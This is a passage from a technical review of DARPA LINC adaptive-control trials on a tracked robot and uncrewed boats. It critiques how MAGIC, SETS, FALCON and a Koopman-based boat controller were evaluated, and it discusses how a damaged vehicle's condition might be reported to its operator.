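In 2023 the LINC teams took their systems to Sandia National Laboratories, where a person drove the robot with a joystick. The Caltech software predicted the path the driver wanted, a planner chose a safe path, and MAGIC followed it. These trials used the constant-basis version, so they tested adaptive control with a planner but did not test the neural network.

The course had four main exercises. The chicane was a winding path about 0.9 metres wide, which left 25 cm on each side of the robot, and the organisers slowed the robot's tracks as it drove through. The carpet ramp combined this fault with slippery wood and patches of carpet, so the two tracks gripped differently. The third exercise was a narrowing corridor, where the robot's tracks were again degraded. The last was a series of wooden wedges, where the organisers added no fault but the robot often lost its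 grip.

The table gives the typical errors and the times for the chicane and the ramp.

| Exercise | System | Speed error | Turn-rate error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicane | off | about 0.28 m/s | 0.45 rad/s | 16.4 s |
| Chicane | on | 0.16 m/s | 0.36 rad/s | 44.4 s |
| Carpet ramp | off | 0.96 m/s | 0.59 rad/s | 20.0 s |
| Carpet ramp | on | 0.36 m/s | 0.32 rad/s | 39.2 s |

The robot made four runs through each of the two exercises, the corridor and the wedges. The speed error fell by 33% in one exercise and 64% in the other, and the turn-rate error fell by about 40% in both. The times rose by 14% and 32%.

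These reductions overstate what MAGIC achieved, because Lupu and colleagues measured error against different targets with the system off and on. With it off, they compared the robot's motion with the joystick command, and with it on, they compared the robot's motion with the motion the planner chose. Suppose the driver demands a turn of 1.0 rad/s and the robot manages only 0.4, an error of 0.6. If the planner reduces the demand to 0.5 and the robot still turns at 0.4, the error falls to 0.1, although the robot has moved in the same way.

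Something like this probably happened on the carpet ramp. With the system off, the robot barely responded when the driver tried to turn. With it on, the robot followed gentler turn commands that reduced the risk of tipping over. This is sensible behaviour, but the robot's response improved partly because the planner's commands were less demanding.

The robot also drove more slowly with the system on, and on the chicane it took about 2.7 times as long. A slower robot tends to make smaller speed errors even if its control is no better. Dividing each error by the average speed roughly corrects for this, assuming the robot covered the same distance in both conditions. After this correction, the chicane error rose by about half with the system on, while the errors in the other three exercises fell by 23% to 52%. Those three results are therefore more convincing, although the different targets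 affect them too.

A cleaner experiment would use the same planner and driver in both conditions and switch only the adaptation on and off. The indoor test made this kind of comparison, but without a driver or obstacles. The Sandia trials do show that the controller could run fast enough for a person to steer through it. Lupu and colleagues report that the driver noticed no added delay between the joystick and the robot.

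DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) reports that the controllers tested at Sandia were the size of a mobile phone. In one incident, high winds damaged a robot's treads, and the robot finished an uphill stretch with its body positioned like a sail, so the wind pushed it along. DARPA describes this as behaviour nobody had designed. A single incident without measurements isn't enough to tell whether the software would do it again or whether the wind happened to help.

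### A planner that accounts for weaker motors

Caltech's planner also matters, because a controller that accurately follows an unsafe path will still hit the wall. Riviere, Lathrop and Chung (2024) describe the planner, SETS, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems*. They developed it partly during LINC and tested various versions at Sandia.

SETS simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the most promising ones. A planner that chose among nine commands every tenth of a second would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sequences for the next 1.6 seconds, too many to simulate in full. SETS instead makes fewer decisions, each of which selects a longer manoeuvre.

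SETS finds useful manoeuvres by approximating the robot's equations near its current state with linear ones and calculating how far a fixed amount of control effort could move the robot in each direction of its state. For the tracked robot, the two main directions are driving forward or backward and turning. When a motor weakens, the same effort turns the robot less, so SETS considers gentler turns. An adaptive controller supplies the updated equations, so the estimate of the damage affects the planned path as well as the commands to the tracks.

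The test course measured 20 by 10 metres. A disturbance signal reduced the limits of the drive motors by 25%, separately or together, and switched on and off at random roughly every ten seconds. SETS produced a new 1.6-second plan every tenth of a second. In one part of the chicane with less than 5 cm of clearance, it slowed the robot from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s and turned it away from the wall without new input from the driver.

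The same professional driver drove with and without SETS. In one selected run of the course, Riviere and colleagues counted six collisions and tip-overs for the driver alone and none with SETS. The count with SETS excludes a collision that occurred while someone had mistakenly switched the autonomy off for a few seconds.

The researchers had told the driver to try to force safety errors in both conditions. This rigorously tests how well the planner handles bad commands, but a driver trying to avoid the walls would probably have hit them fewer than six times without the planner. The published counts come from a selected run, so they cannot establish a failure rate. A planner that avoids obstacles would also prevent many collisions on a healthy robot. To isolate the benefit of knowing about the weaker motors, the researchers would have to run SETS with both the old and the updated equations.

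SETS replaces unsafe commands, but its plan for the next 1.6 seconds doesn't give a driver a usable limit. *A Safety-Critical Framework for UGVs in Complex Environments* (Wei, Gan and Burdick, 2024) comes closer by turning errors in the model into a safety distance. Wei and colleagues recorded how far a tracked robot's motion differed from its model, with and without its flippers and on both rubber and foam flooring. They then used conformal prediction, which Reuter and colleagues applied to damaged cars, to put a probable upper bound on the error. From this they calculated how far the robot might stray from its path, and made the planner keep at least that distance from obstacles. A version for human drivers corrects the joystick commands.

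A driver could understand such a distance directly. If the robot might stray by 30 cm, it could not safely enter the Sandia chicane at that setting, because the chicane leaves only 25 cm of clearance on each side. But the distance comes from data the researchers collected beforehand, so if damage changed the errors, they would need new data before anyone could trust the figure.

### FALCON on the water

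Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with MIT on a LINC controller called FALCON. The company's *Aurora Develops Adaptive Control Architecture for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2023) describes a system that should detect a loss of stability quickly and restore control while the vessel keeps moving. The team began with 1.5-metre uncrewed boats and, Aurora later reported, moved to a 5-metre boat for the programme's first phase.

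The main task imitates refuelling or resupply at sea, in which two ships sail close together. Aurora Flight Sciences (2024) reported tests of this task and of an automated passage through a simulated Suez Canal, both on the Charles River in Boston. Holding position beside another ship is difficult because water speeds up between the hulls and its pressure drops, which pulls the ships together. A boat with a failed thruster has less force to resist this pull.

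In the Tech Briefs video *LINCing on the Charles River for AI-Enabled Safety Control Tests*, engineers describe a test that combined failed thrusters, simulated forces between the boats and drag from a bucket. The baseline controller could not recover, but the LINC controller did and completed the task. The test suggests that the boat still had enough thrust and that the baseline controller caused the failure. But it does not show how often FALCON would succeed, and a better-tuned conventional controller might also have recovered.

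A thruster also wore out unexpectedly during the Charles River tests. LINC is meant to handle such unplanned faults, which researchers seldom get to observe. The engineer who described the fault did not report a successful recovery, and said the programme was still exploring how to detect and compensate for this kind of failure.

Aurora and MIT held a larger demonstration in late 2025, using the 1.5-metre boat beside the 5-metre one. Wind, thruster failures and simulated suction between the hulls disturbed the smaller boat. In the assisted mode, a person steered and FALCON compensated for the hazards. In the guided mode, the person set the desired speed and position, and FALCON steered. Aurora Flight Sciences reported the time the boat spent within a preset safe zone and how much guided control reduced its recovery time. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, reported the reduction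 for assisted control.

| Control | Time in safe zone | Average recovery time, compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 63% | – |
| AI-assisted | 82% | 34% shorter |
| AI-guided | 94% | 61% shorter |

Time outside the safe zone fell from 37% under manual control to 18% with assistance and 6% with guidance. These are large differences, but the company doesn't report the number of runs or operators, or how much results varied between them. If the same operator always started with manual control, for example, practice could explain some of the improvement.

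The demonstration also had no ordinary autopilot for comparison. Holding a boat at a fixed distance from another requires constant small corrections, which an autopilot can make without tiring, even if it never adapts. FALCON's advantage over manual control could therefore come partly from automation in general. Testing a well-tuned fixed autopilot against the same hazards, and running all the controllers without hazards, would help separate the effects of automation and adaptation.

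Results from small boats don't transfer directly to ships. For hulls of the same shape, the time taken by wave-related motion grows with the square root of the length, so a 150-metre ship's motions would take about ten times as long as those of the 1.5-metre boat. The ship's controller would have longer to learn about a failure, but the crew would also wait longer to find out whether a correction had worked.

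Aurora planned another demonstration for the summer of 2026, but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

### Recalculating where a damaged boat can go

A system from Purdue University and the defence company Saab comes closest to DARPA's full specification. It runs on a WAM-V, an uncrewed boat. One component learns a model of the boat from onboard measurements, another detects when the boat's behaviour has changed enough to require a new model, a third recalculates the controller's gains, and a fourth uses the new model to calculate reachable sets.

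The model rests on a mathematical idea called the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear machine with linear equations by adding variables. For example, take the two equations

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.9*x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*+1) = 0.5*y*(*t*) + *x*(*t*)²

The square makes the second equation nonlinear. If *z* stands for *x*², then *z*(*t*+1) = 0.81*z*(*t*), and *y*(*t*+1) = 0.5*y*(*t*) + *z*(*t*). All three equations are now linear. Few real machines can be described exactly by linear equations in a small number of variables, so the Purdue team trains a neural network to find variables that work approximately. Linear equations make it much easier to recalculate the gains and the reachable sets while the boat is moving.

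The team has shown the boat following waypoints and holding its position in conditions that were not given to the controller in advance. The team has also calculated forward reachable sets in real time. An operator deciding whether to approach a pier would also need the backward reachable set, to know whether the boat could get away again.

Holding position, like gentle flight, makes relearning harder because it provides little information about how the boat responds to large commands. If a thruster weakens while the boat is holding position in calm water, the new model may predict the effects of small corrections well but give the wrong limits for a strong wind. A reachable set based on that model would also be wrong.

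### How much the trials tested reporting

Almost all the published results from these trials concern control: speed errors, collisions, time in a safe zone and time to recover. Lupu and colleagues list reducing the driver's mental workload as one aim of the Sandia course, but report no measurement of it. Demonstrations of the Purdue and Saab system show the boat's motion and the calculation of information an operator could use, but they don't show an operator making a better decision with it.

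Riviere and colleagues report that drivers preferred a system that tracked the speed they commanded over one that drove to a chosen point. This helps in designing the controls, but it does not show what drivers understood about the robot's condition. The researchers also report that an inexperienced driver could complete the course safely with SETS, which suggests that a driver does not need to understand the damage as long as the planner handles it correctly.

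Successful adaptation may make reporting harder. Lupu and colleagues write that, on the chicane, MAGIC made the track fault "almost imperceptible to the driver" after a brief initial period. Similarly, a speaker in the Tech Briefs video wants a truck with a burst tyre to feel as if nothing had happened while the driver steers to the roadside. A driver who feels nothing unusual has no reason to slow down or stop, so the system would have to warn the driver clearly while keeping the handling smooth.

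The robot's slower driving gave the Sandia driver an ambiguous hint, because the planner might slow down for a weak track, a slippery surface or a nearby wall. The driver should respond differently to each, by stopping for repairs, choosing another route or waiting until the passage widens.

In the constant-basis version of MAGIC, the four weights show directly how much the robot's response to each command has changed. A display could use them to report, for example, that the robot is turning at 40% of its normal rate. The weights alone could not identify the cause, because a slipping track and a slow one can reduce turning by the same amount. A driver could check for slipping by moving to firm ground and seeing whether the turning rate recovers.

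An operator would usually find a limit on the task more useful than a list of weights. Suppose a boat has two thrusters that produce 50 N each, just enough to hold its position against a 10 m/s wind that pushes it with a force of 100 N. If one thruster fails, the boat can hold its position only in winds of up to about 7 m/s, because wind force grows with the square of wind speed. This assumes that the boat can still keep its heading. The crew could compare that figure with the weather forecast and decide whether to postpone a refuelling.

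To test reporting separately, researchers would keep the adaptive controller running in every trial and change only what the operator sees. After a hidden thruster failure, they might ask the operator to hold position in a 9 m/s wind, which the example boat could no longer do. They would measure whether the operator recognised that the boat could not do the task and called it off before the boats collided. Some trials would need a harmless disturbance instead of a failure, to check that the display did not make operators abandon tasks the boat could still complete.
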